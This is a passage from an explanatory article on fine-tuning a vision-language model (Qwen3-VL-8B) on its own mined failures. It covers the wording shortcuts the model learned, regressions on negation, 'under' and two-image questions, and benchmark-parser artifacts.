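The wording of the mined questions explains how this could happen. Of the 300 negation pairs in the first held-out set, 281 are about objects that are present. When a knife is present, the answer to "Is there a knife?" is yes and the answer to "Is there no knife?" is no, so a model can answer both by checking whether the question contains a negation. That rule solves 93.7% of these pairs without the image, but it fails on every pair about an absent object. The unconditioned test has equal numbers of pairs about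 present and absent objects, so the rule solves only half of them.

Wrong labels probably strengthen the habit. When the annotations list a motorcycle that isn't in the picture, the recorded answer to "Is there no motorcycle?" is "no". The untrained model correctly answers "yes" from the picture and is marked wrong, so training rewards it for ignoring the picture. Neuhaus and Hein found that labels wrongly recording an object as present are over five times as common as labels wrongly recording one as absent.

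The problem did not show up on any of the development benchmarks, where the unverified model scored within 0.7 points of the verified one. On NegVQA, which tests negation, it improved from 62.3% to 69.3%. A team that relied only on repair accuracy and standard benchmarks would have released this model as an improvement.

The verified model also did worse on questions about absent objects, falling to 65.9%, because such questions are rare in its training data too. Verification removes wrong labels but doesn't correct an imbalance in what the questions ask about.

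### What the wording gives away

To find out how much of the repair score a model could get without the images, Qi and Wang trained simple classifiers (logistic regressions) on the text of the training questions. The classifiers got both answers right on 73.2% of the held-out failure pairs. Random guessing would get both right on 25% of pairs, or 50% if the guesser knew that the two answers differ. The trained VLM, which also had the images, scored only 9.6 points higher than the classifiers.

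The generator's counting questions are singular only when they ask about a count of one, so a model can try using the wording as a cue, answering yes to singular questions and no to plural ones.

- If the true number is one and the false number is six, the rule gets both questions right.
- If the true number is three and the false number is one, it gets both wrong.
- If the numbers are three and five, it says no to both and gets one wrong.

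The rule works only when the true number is one. That is the case in 78.7% of the held-out counting failures and 91.3% of the unconditioned counting pairs, so a model can score well on both without counting. With the images blacked out, the trained VLM still solved 76.6% of the counting failures, close to what the rule would achieve.

Both the grammar and the numbers in the questions are cues to the answer. A reworded version of the test removed the contrast between singular and plural, but the rule "say yes when the question asks about one" still solved 78.7% of the pairs. Removing this cue would require changing the numbers, for instance by making "one" the false number as often as it is the true number.

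The counting cue comes from the generator, so it is present whether or not the model failed the pair. The negation cue comes mainly from mining the model's failures, since the classifiers solved 93.7% of the negation failures but only 50.0% of the unconditioned negation pairs. A model's failures resemble one another, and that resemblance can reveal the answers. Over all five types, the classifiers solved 67.3% of the unconditioned pairs, so even on that test a model can get many answers right by guessing from the text. On the 244 unconditioned pairs that the classifiers got wrong, the unverified model's score fell from 84.8% to 57.4%.

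The classifiers measure how much the wording of the questions reveals about the answers, and the black images test how much of that the VLM has learned to use. With black images, the VLM solved 1.9% of the held-out failures before training and 47.5% after training on verified failures. The result doesn't depend much on the images being black, since one of the trained models solved 46.2% with unrelated photographs and 48.3% with black images. The gap was much larger on negation, where it solved 45.3% with unrelated photographs and 70.0% with black images.

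A model may rely on the wording when it has no image and still use the image when it has one, so the 47.5% figure does not show that the model ignores the image on that share of the questions. The comparison is more informative when the image makes no difference. On negation failures, the verified model did 25.2 points better with the images than without them, while the unverified model did 6.0 points worse on average. Only this test and the unconditioned pairs exposed the unverified model's shortcut in the study.

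Testing only the untrained model without images would have missed the danger, since it scored almost zero. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that, for benchmarks in general, a blind test shows only what a model can already guess and misses what it could learn to guess. They trained a text-only model on part of each benchmark's questions and tested it on the rest. This raised its score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench, which both use questions made from templates. On MMMU, which doesn't use templates, the score fell by 0.7 points.

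They also fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. The training and test scenes were different, so checking for memorised examples would not have revealed a problem.

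## A controlled repair experiment: what carried over and what broke

The repair score of 82.8% comes from questions made with the same generator, templates and selection rule as the training data. Qi and Wang also took the model trained on verified failures and tested it on material less like that data: pairs drawn regardless of failure, reworded questions, another group's photographs, and tasks the repair never covered. The model became much better at judging whether one object is above another, but it got worse at several things it could do before. Some of those losses appeared only when the question format changed.

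### Gains and losses on unconditioned pairs

The table shows the share of the 747 unconditioned pairs on which each model got both answers right. The two middle columns show the controls, one trained on replay alone and the other on VisMin's image edits.

| Type | Untrained | Replay only | VisMin edits | Verified failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relation | 66.7 | 60.7 | 67.8 | 96.8 |
| Negation | 88.7 | 83.3 | 79.3 | 79.7 |
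| Attribute | 88.0 | 88.7 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Object existence | 95.9 | 95.9 | 91.8 | 96.6 |
| Counting | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 98.8 |
| All | 87.4 | 85.3 | 84.5 | 92.4 |

Training on verified failures raised the overall score by 5.0 points, with a 95% interval of 2.5 to 7.5. The model corrected 73.8% of its former errors but got 4.9% of the pairs it used to get right wrong. Gains on spatial relations alone would have raised the overall score by about six points, but losses on negation lowered it by almost two. On the four other types combined, the model scored 1.3 points lower than before training.

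Most of the spatial gain came from above/below pairs, where training raised accuracy from 42.9% to 95.6%. The untrained model already got 91.8% of left/right pairs right, and training raised this to 98.1%. Accuracy also rose from 70.8% to 97.5% on the 48 spatial pairs that the text-only classifiers got wrong, so the wording of the questions doesn't explain the improvement and the model must be using the image.

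However, the 96.8% applies only to clear cases. The researcher labelled 372 spatial pairs to get 150 usable ones. In 153 of them, at least one question had no answer a person could read off the image, and in 68 more, both questions had the same answer. The generator produces many spatial questions that make little sense, and the test excludes them.

### Why negation got worse

The entire drop in accuracy was on absent objects, where accuracy fell to 65.9%, while on present objects it rose from 89.3% to 93.6%. Only 146 of the 2,400 negation pairs in the training data involve absent objects, compared with 75 of the 150 in the unconditioned test.

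Qi and Wang traced the loss by measuring the model's preference for the correct answer in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers. They split this into the log-odds with no usable image and the amount the image adds. On negations about absent objects, the first part fell by 10.3 and the second rose by only 3.9. The model had learned from the wording to favor the answer that fits a present object, and adding an image, such as a kitchen without a toaster, often didn't shift the log-odds enough to correct the answer.

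A second training set, made of randomly drawn pairs, supports this explanation. In that set, 23.4% of the negations were about the existence of an absent object, compared with 1.9% in the set of failures. The model trained on random pairs still got 24 of 25 test pairs of this kind right, the same as before training, while the model trained on failures got 18. But the random set had only eight negations about a spatial relation with an absent object, and on that kind that model's score dropped from 18 of 25 to 4. With 25 test pairs of each kind, these figures are rough, though the drop from 18 to 4 is far too large to be chance.

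Mining failures makes this imbalance hard to avoid. If a model rarely fails a kind of question, the mined data will contain few examples of it, and training can then undo the skill because too little of the data reinforces it. General replay didn't prevent the loss. The model trained on replay alone got 59 of the 75 absent-object pairs right, down from 66, so part of the decline may not come from the repair data. Adding negations that the model already answers correctly would be a more direct remedy.

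### Failures or random pairs

Qi and Wang also used the random pairs to test whether choosing failures matters. They drew pairs regardless of whether the model failed them, passed them through the same three judges, and trained on 12,000 with the same balance of types. The table compares one training run on failures with one on random pairs.

| Test | Random verified pairs | Verified failures |
|---|---|---|
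| Held-out failures, first set | 73.4 | 82.8 |
| Held-out failures, second set | 74.8 | 83.3 |
| Held-out failures, first set, with black images | 32.7 | 48.3 |
| Unconditioned pairs | 92.0 | 92.8 |

Training on selected failures instead of random pairs added 8.5 points (interval 6.6 to 10.5) on the second set of failures, which was not used to choose the recipe. On the unconditioned pairs, it added 0.8 points (interval −0.8 to 2.5). Training on random pairs also brought spatial accuracy to 96.0%, so nearly all of the real improvement did not require selecting failures.

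Much of the extra repair seems to come from wording cues. The gap between the two models is largest on negation and object existence. On negation, the gap is 54 pairs in the second set, and 38 of those concern the negated existence of an object that is present. The model trained on random pairs had seen more questions of this kind in training. With the images blacked out, it solved 7.6% of them, while the model trained on failures solved 63.9%. The model trained on failures had evidently learned the usual answer to such questions when they are drawn from a set of failures.

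Random pairs also required less judging. The judges kept 72.5% of them but only 33.1% of the failures, so getting 12,000 training pairs would mean judging roughly 16,600 random pairs or 36,300 failures.

The diagnosis still has some value. About 2,750 of the random pairs were also failures, since the model fails so many spatial questions, and spatial relations made up a fifth of each set. The comparison shows that selecting individual failures adds little once the trainers have picked the right skills. Yao and colleagues found something similar with larger training sets, where most of the gain came without matching examples to the model's errors.

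Data from another source did much worse. Qi and Wang trained on *VisMin* in two formats with the same budget. The version converted to yes/no questions repaired 27.0% of the held-out failures, while the original format, in which the model chooses between captions or images, repaired 17.5%. The yes/no version helped most where its topics overlapped with the test, repairing 53.8% of counting failures and 35.4% of spatial ones. On unconditioned pairs, neither version raised the overall score, and spatial accuracy stayed within two points of the untrained model's.

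Image quality may be one reason. A language model proposes the layout of each VisMin spatial scene, and image generators draw it and then swap the objects. Human reviewers passed only 26% of the candidate images for VisMin's test set at the first check, mainly because the counting and spatial images looked unnatural. The training images did not go through that check. The experiment's test also favoured Qi and Wang's own data, so they conclude only that generic minimal-change data does not repair these particular failures.

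### New wording

The unconditioned test uses the same templates as the training data. To see how much of the spatial gain depended on those templates, Qi and Wang rewrote the 150 spatial pairs in two ways. One version paraphrased the question. The other swapped the two objects and reversed the relation, so that "a car above a skateboard" became "a skateboard below a car".

| Wording of the spatial pairs | Untrained | Trained on verified failures |
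|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.7 | 96.8 |
| Paraphrased | 62.0 | 87.3 |
| Objects swapped, relation reversed | 70.0 | 94.5 |

About 25 points of the 30-point gain remained after either change. Paraphrasing lowered the trained model's score by 9.5 points, mostly on above/below, so part of the repair depends on specific wording. The drop was larger on the held-out failures, where paraphrasing lowered spatial repair from 92.9% to 76.8%. Overall repair there fell from 82.8% to 75.4%.

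The training answers may partly explain why some of the repair was lost when the questions changed. A model trained on bare "Yes" and "No" lost only 2.3 points of spatial repair, against 16.1 for the models that learned to add a sentence of explanation. Those sentences came from eight templates per type (19 for negation), and learning to complete them could have tied the models' answers to the phrasing of the question. But the model trained on bare answers drifted towards "yes" on object-presence questions, so neither style was better throughout.

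### New photographs and a lost "under"

Qi and Wang used What'sUp to test on photographs from outside COCO and GQA. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) created the dataset for *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, photographing 205 pairs of household objects in four spatial relations each. In half of the photographs, an object is on, under, to the left of or to the right of a table or chair. In the rest, two objects stand in front of, behind or beside each other on a tabletop. The original task is to pick the right caption from four that differ only in the preposition. In 2023, the best of 18 models scored 47.8%. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 97.6% before any repair, so its score could fall much further than it could rise.

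Qi and Wang used this caption task and also asked yes/no questions in their own template. For a scarf under a table, the model had to answer yes for "under" and no for "on".

| Test | Untrained | Replay only | Random verified pairs | Verified failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, objects under others | 84.5 | 88.3 | 45.6 | 26.4 |
| Yes/no, objects on others | 86.4 | 87.4 | 93.2 | 91.1 |
| Yes/no, left and right | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

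Accuracy fell by 58 points on the 103 photographs of one object under another. But when the same model chose among captions, it picked the right one for all 103, and its overall caption score was 97.7%.

The error is one-sided. When shown the scarf under the table, the trained model almost always agreed that it was under the table (99.8%), but 70.3% of the time it also agreed that it was on the table. The untrained model made that mistake 11.7% of the time. On average, the trained model gave the false "yes" a log-probability only 1.3 above that of "no", compared with a margin of 7.7 for the true "yes". That difference would be enough to choose the right caption, since the right description only has to score higher than the others. In a yes/no question, the false description has to score below a threshold, and training had raised "on" slightly above it.

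No repair question contained the word "under". The questions about "above" and "below" seemed the most likely cause of the error, so Qi and Wang trained one more model without any pairs that used directional words. It accepted the false "on" for 79.6% of the "under" photographs, and now also the false "under" for 86.4% of the "on" photographs. In this one run, training on objects, colours, numbers and negation was enough to make the model accept vertical relations whether or not they held, and the directional pairs seem to have corrected some of that. Qi and Wang are cautious about this result because the run also changed the mix of question types and repeated some pairs.

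The wording of the question mattered as much as the picture. The trained model got 99.6% right when the questions about the "under" photographs used "below" and "above". But when objects were on top of furniture, it agreed that they were "above" it in only 46.0% of photographs, compared with 99.0% for the untrained model.

That last result raises the possibility that the main spatial gain came partly from learning what the generator means by "above" and "below". The untrained model also answered "above" and "below" questions correctly for 96.1% of the "under" photographs, so it could tell which of two objects was higher in a plain scene. Its 42.9% on the generator's above/below pairs may have had more to do with the meaning of the words than with its ability to see the positions. The generator defines the relations by position in the frame, so a distant car counts as above a nearby skateboard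 if it appears higher in the picture, though someone judging by physical height would disagree. Training may have taught the model this convention, which would fit with it now being less likely to call a mug on a table "above" the table. The gain would still be useful for questions about position in the frame.

### Skill and answering habit

If a model picks the right caption for a photograph but then answers a yes/no question about it wrongly, the information is in the network and the error arises in producing the answer. *Tinted Frames* (Fan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in models that had not been repaired. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly in its own words and asked them again in yes/no or multiple-choice form. Three families of open models each got more than 15% of the reworded GQA questions wrong. In one family, for which the paper breaks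 down results by task, spatial relations and counting were affected most. With yes/no wording, the share of attention on the relevant part of the image fell from 19% to about 12%.

*What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect with positions. A model that had to give an object's position as one of nine pixel coordinates was right only 20.0% of the time. When the question supplied the coordinate and asked which object was there, using coordinates lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

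Given these results, a low score before training may reflect a problem with answering, in which case a large gain is easy to get and is weak evidence of better perception. A fall after training may likewise reflect a problem with answering. But a user who asks whether the scarf is on the table still gets the wrong answer, even if another phrasing would have worked.

### Benchmarks registered in advance

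Qi and Wang fixed the scoring rules for the four outside benchmarks before testing any trained model on them. CV-Bench has a 2D part on counting and relations and a 3D part on depth and distance. MMVP contains questions about fine visual details, MME covers a broad range of yes/no questions, and BLINK consists of perception tasks, some involving several images.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Replay only | Random verified pairs | Verified failures |
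|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench 2D | 78.4 | 80.3 | 80.9 | 81.4 |
| CV-Bench 3D | 93.6 | 93.0 | 93.5 | 93.6 |
| MMVP | 59.3 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| BLINK | 68.5 | 67.0 | 65.8 | 65.2 |
| MME perception (points) | 1739 | 1726 | 1766 | 1757 |

Before rounding, the gain on CV-Bench 2D is 2.9 points (interval 1.1 to 4.8) and the loss on BLINK is 3.3 points (1.4 to 5.1). The other three benchmarks show no clear change. Both shifts persisted across three training runs.

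The controls suggest that the spatial repair did not cause the gain on CV-Bench, a test built by another group. Training on replay data alone raised the score by 1.8 points. Counting questions improved by 2.2 to 3.6 points in every trained model, including the replay-only one, while relation questions never improved by more than 2.1. The spatial repair gained 30 points on the generator's own spatial pairs but only about two on CV-Bench's relation questions. CV-Bench may contain few questions of the kind the model used to fail, since the model scored well on left and right from the start.

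### The MMBench gain and the parser

On MMBench, one of the five development benchmarks, the official score rose from 77.6% to 84.1%, but replay alone, with no repair data, raised it to 83.5%. Without that comparison, the rise would look like the experiment's best evidence of broad improvement. It is about the size of the gains that AuditDM and DPE reported on some general benchmarks.

The 6.5-point gain on MMBench came from the official parser, which could read more of the trained model's responses than of the untrained model's. MMBench presents each question several times with the options in a different order and gives credit only if every answer is right, so one unreadable response can lose the credit for the whole group. On the 1,132 groups that the parser could read for both models, each model got exactly 1,000 right. When a language model read the responses instead, the trained model's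 score differed from the untrained model's by −0.3 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 0.8.

*MMBench* (2023) warned that exact matching could mislead when models don't reply with an option letter, and used GPT-4 to match responses to options. Qi and Wang's extractor also matches responses to options. It agreed with a human reader on 59 of the 60 free-form responses checked from the registered benchmarks.

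The parser could create an apparent gain or hide a loss. On BLINK, the official parser could not read 12.7% of the untrained model's responses but read all of the trained model's. Using it would have changed the BLINK result from a 3.3-point loss to a 0.7-point gain, and increased the CV-Bench 2D gain from 2.9 points to 6.8.

In *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, Hasan and Lwowski (2026) measured how much scoring rules alone can change a result. They scored the same responses from five open models under different rules for unreadable answers. On a benchmark of industrial defects, two models gained 21 and 22 points when the scoring program matched unreadable answers to the option closest in spelling instead of marking them wrong. The other three, which reliably gave a letter, scored the same under every rule. People checked 110 unreadable responses and found that only 23% settled on an option,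 yet the closest-spelling rule marked 72% correct. Marking them all wrong was also unfair, since 17% stated the right answer in words. Hasan and Lwowski recommend publishing the share of unreadable answers and scores under at least two rules. These figures matter even more in before-and-after comparisons, because fine-tuning can change how readable a model's answers are.

### Two images at once

The BLINK loss was concentrated in the four tasks that show two images, where the trained model fell by 10.8 points on average. Single-image tasks rose by 0.4 points, and tasks with three or four images fell by 1.4. Qi and Wang studied the problem more closely on the relation part of VisMin's test. The model is given two images that differ in one spatial relation and picks the one that fits a caption, then does the same for the opposite caption, and both choices have to be right.

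| Model | Both captions right | Different images chosen | Right when different | Median length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.3 | 77.2 | 96.3 | 131 |
| Replay only | 48.4 | 50.0 | 96.8 | 2 |
| Verified failures, five runs | 49.6 | 51.4 | 96.5 | 2 |

The first score is the product of the next two. When the trained model picked different images for the two captions, it was right as often as before. But it now picked the same image for both captions in about half of the 622 cases, which cannot be right. It had also stopped describing both images before choosing, as it did before training, and answered only "First" or "Second".

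The loss extended to above/below cases, where accuracy fell from 61.8% before training to 50.3% after, even though the same training had more than doubled the model's accuracy on above/below questions about a single image. A skill repaired in one format can evidently end up weaker in another.

Asking the trained model to describe each image before choosing recovered an average of 10.7 points, somewhat under half of the loss, with a range of 6.1 to 15.4 over five runs. The same request slightly lowered the untrained model's score, from 74.3% to 72.5%. So the trained model still had some of the ability it seemed to have lost, since the prompt does not improve scores in general.

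Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, offer a possible reason why describing helps. In ten VLMs, they shifted the internal representation of an object towards a different position, such as the top-left corner, and checked whether the answer changed to match. When the prompt asked the model to think step by step, the effect at the object's word was almost entirely blocked in eight of the ten. When the prompt asked it to describe where the object was, the effect appeared in all ten. They tested single images and models without repair training, so the link to this case is only suggestive.

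Qi and Wang's other remedy changed the replay data. They replaced 1,500 image descriptions with choices between two ordinary photographs. The untrained model answered these, and they kept only the ones where it chose correctly for both captions. The first run reached 76.0%, slightly above the untrained model, and on its own would have suggested that the remedy worked completely. Four more runs reached only 55.9% to 60.8%. The average gain over the five runs was 12.4 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 24.7. In the first run, the model went back to describing the images before answering, while in the other four its responses stayed at two or three tokens. The change did not hurt repair accuracy, and the unconditioned score fell by 0.4 points on average.

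Training directly on the task worked better, though only on that task. The model trained on data in VisMin's own format scored 92.1% on the task but lost 4.2 points on BLINK, the largest drop among the data sources that Qi and Wang compared over three runs.

### What replay protects, and what it doesn't

The model trained without replay scored 13.8 points lower on NaturalBench and 8.4 lower on HallusionBench than the untrained model, and 15.3 points lower on MMVP than the model trained with replay. But it scored 93.6% on the unconditioned pairs, no worse than the models trained with replay. A test from the same generator missed most of the damage, just as the development benchmarks had missed the unverified model's trouble with negation.

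*Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) likewise found that VLMs trained for reasoning forget general knowledge and that replaying general data preserves it. But in Qi and Wang's experiment, the replay data alone produced the whole two-image drop. About a third of the target answers came from existing datasets. Most of these were short, such as "yes" or "no", and they may have taught the model to stop describing what it saw.

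*Forgetting in Language Models* reports a result consistent with this. When the researchers taught a small language model a hardware programming language, ordinary training on substitute replay text made forgetting worse than no replay. Penalising changes in the model's predictions on that same text almost eliminated forgetting. A natural next test for the repair experiment would be to replay only the model's own answers, or to use this kind of penalty. Terse habits don't fully explain the results, though, because the model trained without replay wrote longer answers (a median of 69 tokens) and did even worse on the two-image task, at 41.5%.

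This kind of forgetting is often a change in what a model tends to say. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, taught VLMs to count and found that some then captioned pictures with lines like "There are 2 photos in the photo". The more likely a model became to produce numbers, the more it lost on other benchmarks, and later training on a different task recovered part of the loss. They reduced forgetting by choosing which weights to train. Over sequences of five new skills, training the whole language model gained 31.8 points on the new tasks and lost 23.3 on eight other benchmarks, while training only the attention layers gained 24.9 and lost 0.6, with no replay. Qi and Wang trained both the attention layers and the feed-forward layers between them, so training only the attention layers remains an option for repair.

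*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hidden knowledge from erased knowledge in language models trained on invented biographies. While a model learned new facts, its recall of some old ones collapsed and then partly returned, though the old facts never reappeared in training. One shift shared by all the old facts caused most of the collapse, and subtracting that shift prevented it. A slower loss of individual facts was permanent. The points recovered by describing the images seem to reflect hidden knowledge, but nobody has yet shown whether the knowledge behind the remaining two-image loss is hidden or erased.

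### How far the results reach

These results come from one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which is a rather special case. It had one large weakness among the five question types, the above/below questions, and scored 88% or more on the rest. The 30-point spatial gain may therefore be close to the most that such training can achieve. A model with many small weaknesses would have less to gain from fixing each one, while its performance on negation and two-image questions could fall just as much. Every repair question came from a template, so it is unknown whether the method would fix failures on questions that people write freely.

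Some results varied much more between training runs than others. Over five runs, repair varied by 1.4 points and the unconditioned score by 1.0, so the single-run comparison with random pairs is fairly reliable on those two tests. Results varied more on tests less like the training data. The drop on two-image questions ranged from 20.9 to 27.2 points, and the benefit of multi-image replay from 2.6 to 28.9. When Qi and Wang blacked out the What'sUp photographs, the model answered "yes" to between 10.7% and 66.0% of the "under" questions, depending on the run. The published intervals for single-run comparisons account for the choice of test images but not for variation between runs. The finding that random pairs did less harm than failures on the "under" photographs is therefore much less certain than the finding that the two did equally well on the unconditioned pairs.
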